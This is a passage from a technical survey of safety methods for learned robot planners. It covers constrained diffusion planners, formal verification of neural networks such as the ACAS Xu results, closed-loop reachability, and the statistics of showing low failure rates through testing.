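A plan can also have safe waypoints that the robot's commands would never reach. *UniConFlow* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in an earlier planner, SafeFlow, in a simulated car race. Every path SafeFlow planned stayed clear of obstacles and track edges. But when the researchers ran the commands from the same plans through the car's equations of motion, SafeFlow failed completely on the equivalent safety score, because the planned positions did not follow from the planned steering and acceleration.

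UniConFlow and SAD-Flower, the planner by Huang and colleagues, therefore require each planned state to follow from the planned commands, as well as limiting the states and commands themselves. Both add a small push to the network's velocity at each generation step. They calculate the push much as a guard with a control barrier function corrects a command, but that kind of guard assumes that the machine starts inside its limits, whereas random noise usually starts outside them. UniConFlow instead sets a ceiling on the violation that shrinks to zero as the plan is finished. In one version the ceiling is

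r(t) = r(0) × e^(−t/(1−t)),

where t is generation time. The ceiling is 37% of its initial value halfway through, 1.8% at t = 0.8 and about 0.01% at t = 0.9. SAD-Flower leaves the first part of generation alone, then applies a condition that becomes much stricter near the end. Both designs avoid strong corrections early on, when the path is still mostly noise.

The table compares what each method is designed to guarantee about the finished plan at its waypoints.

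| Method | State limits | Command limits | Motion the robot can follow | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Coupled Diffusion | Speed only | No | No | The projection converges |
| Simultaneous MRMP Diffusion | Speed and separation | No | No | The solver finds a valid plan, which it may not |
| UniConFlow | Yes | Yes | Yes | A known, accurate model of the robot |
| SAD-Flower | Yes | Yes | Yes | A solvable correction at every step and an accurate model |
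| DiRecT | Yes | If the engineer includes them | As accurate as the model the engineer supplies | The last correction is solvable |

Yang and colleagues report perfect scores for UniConFlow. After the guided generation, a repair stage tries many variations of the commands, keeps the best ones and repeats until the commands pass its own check for violations, so the program scores 100% whenever it finishes. The more informative result is that it finished, while two optimisation methods had not solved the racing task after 180 seconds.

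In its main tests, SAD-Flower's plans violated no limits on the robot's state or commands, though there were small errors in how each state followed from the last. Its guarantee also weakens if the model of the robot is poor. Huang and colleagues learned a model of a simulated hopping robot from recorded movements. With 1% of the recordings, the plans stayed within the height limit, but with 0.1%, some violated it.

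### Limits on the finished plan only

Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, object to projecting at every step. They argue that only the finished plan has to satisfy the limits, and that forcing a half-formed, noisy path to obey them pulls it away from the behaviour the network learned. At each step, DiRecT instead predicts the finished plan, finds the nearest version that satisfies the limits, and shifts the noisy path by a scaled amount in that direction.

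The test used a maze with new obstacles. The score measures progress on the task, and each figure is an average over 100 runs.

| Method | Broad obstacles: runs without collision (%) | Score | Time per plan (s) | Narrow obstacles: runs without collision (%) | Score | Time per plan (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained diffusion | 0 | 1.60 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.3 |
| Projection at every step | 22 | 1.12 | 46 | 78 | 0.16 | 113 |
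| DiRecT | 97 | 1.50 | 18 | 94 | 1.62 | 98 |

With narrow obstacles, projection at every step made most runs safe, but the score dropped by 90%. This supports the objection, although Giaretta and colleagues adapted the competing methods themselves, and the original developers might have got better results. Generating freely and projecting once at the end was less safe than DiRecT in tests with up to 20 robots.

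DiRecT still had collisions in 3% and 6% of the maze runs. Its guarantee covers only the plan, and the simulated ball, steered by a simple controller, could drift off it. Ruling out such collisions requires a separate proof of how closely the controller tracks the plan.

### Correcting early or late

The main argument for building limits into generation is that an early correction can be small. Suppose a robot is heading for the middle of a box and needs to shift 0.3 metres sideways to clear it. The robot has to turn about 9° if it starts from 2 metres away, but 45° if it starts from 0.3 metres away. A guard that checks only the next action may stop the robot at that closer distance.

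*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies this idea to π0.5. At each of the ten generation steps, the software predicts where the next ten actions would take the gripper. If a predicted position is too close to an obstacle, the software makes the smallest change to the actions that restores the clearance, and the network continues from the changed actions. The method had the following results on the SafeLIBERO benchmark.

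| Method | Runs without collision (%) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, corrects one finished action at a time | 77.9 | 68.1 |
| Correction during generation | 82.8 | 81.6 |

The 13.5-percentage-point gain in task success is the stronger evidence for early correction. It was largest on long tasks, where unfamiliar positions have the most time to cause further errors. The 4.9-point gain in collision avoidance is harder to interpret because English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS figures are identical to those in *VLSA*, where AEGIS had to find obstacles in camera images. Better information about the obstacles could explain some or all of the 4.9-point gain.

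Even with exact positions, 17.2% of runs included a collision. Like AEGIS, the method protects only the gripper. It also treats each obstacle as a sphere, so a box's corners may stick out of it. It covers only the next ten actions, or half a second of movement at 20 actions a second, so an obstacle beyond that has no effect on the plan.

### Computing time, broken paths and wrong maps

The computing time needed to build limits in varies widely between methods. The method of English and colleagues takes less than a millisecond per correction because it adjusts only 30 numbers. In SAD-Flower, a generation step takes about 0.06 seconds with the limits and 0.01 without, so a plan generated in 100 steps could take up to 6 seconds. DiRecT took 0.69 seconds per plan for a simulated robot arm, and all 100 test runs were safe and successful. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.1 metres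 in that time. To reduce computing time, Luan and colleagues suggest projecting only every few steps, always including the last, and starting each calculation from the previous solution.

Projection can also leave a gap in a path. Suppose a path runs straight through a box 60 cm wide at a slight angle, so that one waypoint is 28 cm from the left face and the next is 28 cm from the right. If the software projects each waypoint separately, it moves the first to the left face and the second to the right. The waypoints were 4 cm apart sideways and are now 60 cm apart, with the box between them. Huang and colleagues found such jumps in maze plans from SafeDiffuser, an earlier method that corrects each waypoint independently. When they removed SAD-Flower's condition linking consecutive states, its plans had the same jumps, which is good evidence that the lack of such a condition causes them.

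All of these methods can fail if the map is wrong. In the simulated tests, the software received the obstacles' positions, and in their trial on a real arm, Yang and colleagues located the obstacle with reflective markers and an optical tracker. Projection is especially sensitive to map errors because the nearest permitted point lies on the boundary. In the earlier example, the two robots end up exactly 0.5 metres apart, so if one is 2 cm closer than the software estimates, they violate the limit. Engineers can increase the minimum distance to allow for a known error, as they do for a guard, but no margin can account for an obstacle that is missing from the map.

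The map also becomes outdated while the robot carries out the plan, so a planner with built-in limits still needs a guard that checks each command against the latest sensor readings. The built-in limits should reduce how often the guard has to intervene.

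## Proofs about the neural network itself

Neural network verification tries to prove something about the network before anyone uses it, whereas runtime guards and built-in limits treat the network as untrusted. An engineer specifies a region of inputs and a bound on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to determine whether every input in the region gives an output within the bound. Testing can't prove that the bound always holds, because even a million tests leave almost all of the region untried.

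### Bounds on a tiny network

Many networks consist largely of ReLU neurons. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two such neurons,

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1),

where x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1. Suppose y is a commanded speed in metres per second and must not exceed 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron, one layer at a time. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, is at most 2. Because 2 is above the limit of 1.5, the method cannot prove that y stays within the limit. The true maximum is 1, because y is the distance between x1 and x2. The method overestimates it by treating the two differences as independent, when they are opposites and cannot both equal 1.

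Splitting the problem into cases recovers this fact. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. If x2 is larger, the roles are reversed. The two cases cover every input, and y is at most 1 in both, so the speed limit holds.

A tighter method bounds each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

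y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact without splitting. In larger networks the lines leave gaps that add up over the layers, so the best verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting.

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample (an input that breaks the bound). Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, since 2 is a correct upper bound but doesn't settle whether the 1.5 limit holds. Splitting can make a verifier complete for ReLU networks, because once each neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula and standard optimisation methods can decide each case.

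The drawback is that n neurons can produce up to 2^n cases, so 300 neurons could need about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, many neurons don't need to be split into cases, because their bounds already show that they are always on or always off in the region.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

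Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, became well known for its results on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern on certified aircraft computers. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so the system could still give a bad advisory at points between those tested.

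Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times below leave out the runs that hit the time limit.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, undecided for 4 | 110 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
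| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 11 |
| With an intruder close on the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
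| Three other properties about consistent advice | 1 each | Proved | 83 |

The 35 networks with counterexamples in the second row were not dangerous. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers later judged this acceptable, so the property was stricter than necessary. The counterexample in the sixth row revealed a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

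These results were impressive at the time because earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer. Verifiers have improved quickly since then. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

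### What verifiers can handle now

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and splitting on a graphics processor. It solved 94% of the tasks in the main track (3,164 of 3,373). The table shows its results on four kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | Input values | Tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
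|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| MetaRoom, indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99 |
| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every task on the largest network, VGG-16, but only 61.5% on the transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 tasks changed only a single pixel, which probably leaves most neurons fixed. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The comparison slightly overstates the difficulty of transformers, because their benchmark excluded tasks that a simple method could already prove.

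A vision-language-action model is far larger than any of these networks. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16, and π0 has about 3.3 billion, roughly 24 times as many. Both are built on transformers, so the small transformers are the more relevant comparison, and OpenVLA is about 90,000 times larger than those. A proof about π0 would also have to track the errors through all ten steps that generate its actions.

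The regions are also small. The transformer tasks allow each colour value to change by one level out of 255. The MetaRoom tasks test whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly, typically by a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on a working robot arm shakes by much more than that. Even a perfect score on these tasks would be little evidence that the network will handle the images a robot receives in use.

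Verifiers are also software and can be wrong. The competition's organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, far more than any competitor. This may be an advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most tasks with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always reported a proof could get the same score. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. A long-term aim of the competition is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make such errors much easier to catch.

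### Adding the physics

The ACAS Xu properties concern one output at a time. Closed-loop verification analyses the network, any other controller and the physics together over many time steps. It starts with a set of possible states and calculates every command the network might give, then every state that could result. Repeating this gives a reachable set for each moment, and the proof succeeds if none of the sets overlaps an obstacle. Engineers usually calculate these sets before the robot runs, unlike the reachable sets that guards use.

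The main difficulty is that small overestimates at one step carry into the next and grow. Suppose an arm starts up to 1 cm to either side of its path, and its controller moves it back by half the error at every step. The true error halves each time and is about 0.01 mm after ten steps. A method that treats the error and the correction as unrelated has to allow for a 1 cm error and a 0.5 cm correction in the same direction, which gives 1.5 cm. The bound then grows by half at each step and reaches 58 cm after ten, which is valid but too loose to show that the arm stays near its path.

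As in the tiny network, linear bounds help here because they capture how the correction depends on the error. Analysing many steps in one calculation and dividing the starting set into smaller pieces also help, but both take more computing time.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided much of this problem by working backwards. They began with every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet (152 metres) apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They then calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to check which of those positions would have produced the command needed to reach the later state. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, the distance at which an encounter begins.

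The researchers rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of network runs finite. When they could not prove the rounded system safe, they made the grid finer until they found collisions that also happened with the original networks. These collisions occurred even with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew in a straight line at constant speed.

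Bak and Tran's result is a strong reason not to read the earlier proofs as evidence that the aircraft would stay apart. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks always advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but a network with that property can still advise the turn too late or change its advice halfway through. Bak and Tran were able to prove the rounded system safe after narrowing the range of speeds for the aircraft that follows the advice. Their method works with a network of any size because it only has to run the network, but it needs a small number of inputs. A camera image has too many possible rounded versions to try them all.

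### Verifying a small tracking controller

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, leave the large planner unverified and instead verify a much smaller network that follows its plans. They put the limit for closed-loop verification at a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often have millions of parameters. This limit is consistent with the VGG-16 result, which concerned a single run of a network, because a closed-loop proof must cover perhaps a hundred passes through the controller and the physics. When they tried to directly bound a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed reachable set grew without limit even though the actual paths stayed close together.

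The SaGe-MP method has an offline stage and a stage on the robot. Offline, the planner generates a path, which the software discards if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal. A small neural tracking controller receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points on the path, and outputs a command. In most of the tests, it had two hidden layers of eight neurons each. The verifier chains the controller and the equations of motion together for 100 time steps. For each step, it calculates a box that is guaranteed to contain the robot for every starting state in a given region and every disturbance up to a stated size. If every box is clear of obstacles and the last lies inside the goal, the path goes into a library.

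On the robot, the planner generates a new path as usual, but the software then finds the most similar path in the library, and the controller follows that one. The guarantee therefore holds however bad the new path is, as long as the robot starts inside the verified region.

A larger library makes the substitute path more similar to what the planner proposed. If a fraction p of the planner's samples would be similar enough, drawing

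C ≥ ln(1/α) / p

samples for the library gives at least a 1 − α chance of including one. With p = 5% and α = 1%, this is about 93 samples. The formula assumes that there are no random disturbances and that the controller can safely follow all of the similar paths. If these assumptions fail, the robot may behave less like the original planner, but the safety proof for each stored path still holds.

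Nath and colleagues tested SaGe-MP on three simulated machines.

| Machine | Variables in the state | Motion covered (s) | Time to calculate the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Not stated | 10 | 101 s |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 5 | 123 s on average |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | 5 | 36 minutes |

In the last case, verifying five seconds of flight took 36 minutes, so the method has to prepare its paths in advance. Checking stored boxes against a new arrangement of obstacles is much faster, and took about 0.12 seconds in a test with the planar drone. If every stored path is blocked, the robot needs a separate fallback.

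The next table compares the safety rates of paths from three planners. The diffusion and flow-matching planners controlled the planar drone, and the vision-language model controlled the wheeled robot.

| Planner | Paths tried | Safe when executed directly (%) | Safe with the tracking controller (%) | Safe with verified paths only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 126 | 78.5 | 94.4 | 100 |
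| Flow matching | 108 | 68.5 | 81.5 | 100 |
| Vision-language model | 50 | Not reported | 16 | 100 |

The 100% figures are proven for the model of the machine, so they cover every starting state in the region and every disturbance within the bounds. They are this high largely because the software discards every path it can't verify. The controller improved safety for both drone planners, but 84% of the trials with the vision-language model were still unsafe, because even a good controller can't make a path safe if it runs into an obstacle.

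The paper also shows why random testing is a weak way to find rare failures. In a million simulations of a drone passing an obstacle, the researchers found seven collisions. The reachable set gave an immediate warning because it overlapped the obstacle. An overlap alone does not prove that a collision can happen, since the boxes are larger than the true set, but here the seven collisions confirmed it. The researchers also tried a neural network trained to act as a control barrier function, and only 46.4% of its 1,000 runs stayed safe. Its training had enforced the barrier condition only at sampled states, so the usual proof for barrier functions did not apply.

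There is much less evidence from hardware. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, produced waypoints for a small wheeled robot from a photograph and a written instruction. In one example the robot drove to its goal around the obstacles, and in the other it also had to pass over an item of food. The robot stayed inside the calculated boxes both times. This suggests that the model of the robot's motion was reasonable, but two examples on a slow, stable machine provide little evidence about how a drone in wind or an arm in contact with a person would behave.

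### Images, physics and arithmetic

A verifier can only check a property written as a formula, and many properties that matter near people don't have one. For example, "the arm stops whenever a person is in the image" has no formula because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values contain a person. Competition tasks avoid this problem by starting from one image with known content and allowing slight changes. In a benchmark with a simplified object detector, the property is that the detector still finds the object at least once after any allowed change. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 tasks, so the allowed changes cannot hide the object in those images. The proofs do not cover other images, such as one of a person crouching behind a crate.

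One approach is to let a second network define the images. A VNN-COMP benchmark on aircraft taxiing joins an image generator to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 tasks, which involved checking whether the steering stayed close to a simpler formula. Using the generator makes the problem small enough to solve, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet runway at dusk, for example.

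Another approach is to verify only the part after the image processing. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that bounds on a large visual network take too much computation and are too loose. They freeze that network and measure how much its output changes when the camera moves. They then calculate bounds for the smaller policy that turns this output into actions, and train the policy to keep those bounds tight. They use further test runs to set a limit on how far the actions will deviate, which holds with a stated probability. This division is sensible, but the guarantee is statistical and covers only camera movements like those in the tests.

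More generally, engineers can prove that a claim about a small component holds if the state estimate is accurate enough, then use tests to support that assumption, as they do for guards. A policy that maps images directly to motor commands may have no state estimate to make such an assumption about.

The physics model can also be wrong. The usual remedy is to add a disturbance to every step and prove the property for all disturbances up to some size. For example, if slack in the joints adds at most 2 mm per step to the error of the arm whose controller halves its error at each step, an error of at most 4 mm stays at most 4 mm, because the controller reduces it to at most 2 mm before the slack adds at most 2 mm. If wear increases the slack to 5 mm, the error can reach 10 mm and the proof no longer applies. A larger bound protects against this but enlarges the reachable sets, so fewer plans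 pass. Engineers therefore need to measure the disturbances on the real machine, and measure them again as it ages.

A final limitation is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues specified one version of the software used to check counterexamples, but they still warn that borderline cases can change with the numerical details. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex for speed, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee soundness.

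This is probably the easiest of the three problems to manage. Engineers can require a small margin between the proved bound and the limit, and some verifiers, such as PyRAT, can account for rounding when run on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also run the deployed program and the verified network on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Storing the weights at lower precision, as developers often do to fit a model onto a robot's computer, is a bigger change because it produces a different network. The proof then has to cover the compressed version, and engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain.

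## How much testing supports which failure rate

Proofs about guards and networks rely on figures that engineers can get only from tests, such as the largest sensor error or the weakest braking. Tests also have to catch faults that nobody included in the proof. For both purposes, engineers need to know how many hours of testing without a dangerous failure would show that such failures are rare enough.

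### Targets written for hardware

A safety function, such as a protective stop, is a part of a machine whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a to e, by their probability of dangerous failure per hour. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, covers rates from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million per hour, according to Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses the same range for safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) when a function operates continuously.

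Civil aviation is much stricter. In the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which covers airliners, the limit for a catastrophic failure (one that kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft) is on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

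Engineers usually calculate these rates from data on components. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists the inputs for a performance level as the layout of the safety circuit, the average time before its parts fail dangerously, the share of those failures that self-checks detect, and the precautions against one event disabling several parts. iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a draft guide to the calculation, notes that the models assume constant failure rates. This assumption is reasonable for relays and valves, because manufacturers can measure how often thousands of identical parts fail.

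A learned planner can cause an injury while every component works as designed. Applying an hourly target to it assumes that its dangerous outputs occur at a steady average rate in a stated environment. But a policy might handle bare hands perfectly and fail whenever a worker wears reflective gloves. Its hourly rate would then depend on how many workers wear them, and a figure from one factory would not apply to the next. (Certifiers mostly deal with design errors through checks on the development process, not through a failure rate.)

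The target applies to the whole safety function, which may include a guard. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous action once every 100 hours, and the guard misses 1 in 10,000 of these actions. If the two errors are independent, the combined rate is 0.01 × 0.0001 per hour, or one dangerous failure per million hours. Without the guard, the rate would be 10,000 times higher. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let designers assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so this guard would have been at that limit.

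### What a perfect record shows

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a dangerous failure, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher failure rate would make a test with no failures even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n.

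| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The first row corresponds to the SRT-H gallbladder trial, and the second to the stopping test of the Unitree G1 humanoid.

For a machine that runs continuously, the chance of no failure in T hours at a rate of λ per hour is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. To support a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, engineers need about 3 million failure-free hours, which 1,000 robots running day and night would accumulate in 125 days. For the airliner limit, the same robots would need more than 340 years. A single failure during testing raises the requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

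Published trials fall far short of this. Even if Figure's humanoids had no dangerous failures in their 1,250 hours at the BMW plant, the upper bound on their dangerous failure rate would be 2.4 per thousand hours, which is 2,400 times the limit for level d.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that somebody notices every failure. A thousand robots doing the same job under the same lights provide many hours of testing but little variety. If a fault appears only in low winter sun, 125 days of summer testing will miss it on every robot. Supervised trials can undercount failures, because a person who steps in early prevents them. Engineers can count each intervention as a failure, but this makes a failure-free record much harder to achieve.

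### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a failure probability of 1 in a billion per ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

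Testing faster than real time helps most with systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if software handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a first failure falls to 1.3 years. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and a robot policy may produce 50 actions a second, so testers can skip much less idle time.

Fixing each fault as it appears also improves reliability more and more slowly, because tests find the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control program. Its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 time units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Reaching 130 failures took almost 12 times as long as reaching 40, but the estimate rose less than fourfold.

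Their best-known result concerns a program that has never failed. For an observer with no prior knowledge of its failure rate, the probability that a program with t₀ failure-free hours survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99.2% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without failing, but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

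Adding a second system doesn't remove the problem, because engineers then have to show that both rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failures, and engineers could wrongly take this as evidence of independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

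If a planner and its guard use the same camera, glare can make both miss a person at the same time. The calculated rate of one failure per million hours would then be far too low. Separate sensors make shared failures less likely, but some scenes are hard for every sensor.

None of this sets a single limit for all software, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the common reading that it did. The failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much they can test it. They can demonstrate a rate of one failure per million hours with a large robot fleet, but the fleet has to run for months before anyone knows whether it was safe enough to deploy.

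### What an update does to earlier evidence

Those months of testing cover only one version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a faulty repair can make a program worse by any amount, so a long operating record before the repair puts no firm limit on the failure rate afterwards. The software update behind the MK30 crashes at Pendleton is an example.

If a company updates 1,000 robots every 30 days, each version runs for at most 720,000 hours. Even if a version has no failures in that time, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous failures is 4.2 per million hours. The count of hours restarts with each update, so the fleet could run for ten years without any single version running long enough to show that it meets the limit for level d.

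Engineers can keep some of the earlier evidence if they can show that an update leaves part of the system unchanged. This is hard for a learned planner, because retraining may alter millions of weights and nobody can say which situations the change affects. It is much easier for a separate guard, whose record remains relevant if its code, sensors and computer stay the same. The new planner may still send the guard different kinds of unsafe actions, so engineers should check that the old tests covered them.

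### Making rare failures common in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous conditions more frequent and then correct for having done so. This method, called importance sampling, gives each simulated run a weight:

weight = probability of the run in real use / probability of the run in the simulator.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

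Suppose a robot hits someone only if a person steps into its path just as its sensor drops out. The two events are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per task, so the probability of a collision is 1 in a million. An ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to record 100 collisions. If the engineer raises both probabilities to one half, a quarter of the runs end in a collision, and 400 runs are enough. To correct for the raised probabilities, the engineer weights each collision by (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million. Since a quarter of the runs end in a collision, the estimated rate is a quarter of that weight, or 1 in a million.

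Real machines have many more variables, and the engineer doesn't know in advance which combinations are dangerous. Another method, called splitting, searches for them in stages. The software runs many simulations, picks those in which the robot gets within, say, 1 metre of a person, and continues copies of them with fresh random events until some get within half a metre, and so on. If one run in ten passes each of six stages, the estimated failure rate is 1 in a million, but with 1,000 runs per stage the estimate takes only 6,000 runs.

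The best-known recent result comes from self-driving cars. Feng, Sun and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that training simulated traffic to create dangerous situations for the car under test made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. A similar method could help with robots, since Nath and colleagues needed a million ordinary simulations of a drone to find seven collisions.

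The saving applies only to computing time. If the sensor in the example really drops out once in 100 tasks, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulated runs will not reveal the error. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that the main doubt was now about the test software and the program that decides whether each result is correct.

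### Stopping a comparison early

A person has to reset the scene after each hardware trial, so researchers comparing a new policy with an old one usually run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). Stopping as soon as the new policy is ahead makes a false result more likely. If two policies are equally good and a researcher applies an ordinary 5% test at five points during the trials, the chance of a false result rises from 5% to about 14%.

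Sequential tests let researchers stop at any point while keeping the overall error rate at or below a fixed limit. One such test compares two policies through a series of bets. Both policies attempt the same task, and a round counts only if exactly one succeeds. The researcher starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets half of the current total on the new policy each round, so a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the policies are equally good, each is equally likely to win a round, so the total stays the same on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher can therefore stop once the total reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better, with at most a 5% risk of error. Eight straight wins are enough, because they bring the total to 1.5^8, or about 25.6.

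*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to partial scores and reports needing up to 50% fewer trials on hardware and 70% fewer in simulation. Ranking many policies is harder because the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 190 for 20 policies. The standard correction divides the permitted error among all pairs, so each comparison needs more trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes the permitted error of each settled comparison on to those still open. With four policies from RoboArena, a shared set of real-robot evaluations, this method needed about half as many trials as the standard correction.

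After 5,106 trials of seven policies, AnyRank could not tell the best five apart. Their average progress scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. The method behind the public leaderboard ranked all seven, but its order changed as more data arrived.

These savings apply to average performance, where successes and failures are both common. If one policy injures someone once in a million hours and another does so twice, researchers still have to wait for injuries before they see any difference. Sequential testing can still reject a bad policy quickly, because a policy that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours will probably do so long before the 3 million hours are up.

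### Adding prior evidence

Engineers rarely start with no knowledge of a machine. In a Bayesian argument, they state their earlier belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution and update it with the test results. In a simple version of the model that Littlewood and Strigini use, earlier evidence counts as b hours of failure-free operation. After t₀ further hours without a failure, the probability that the true rate is below λ is

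1 − e^(−λ(b + t₀)).

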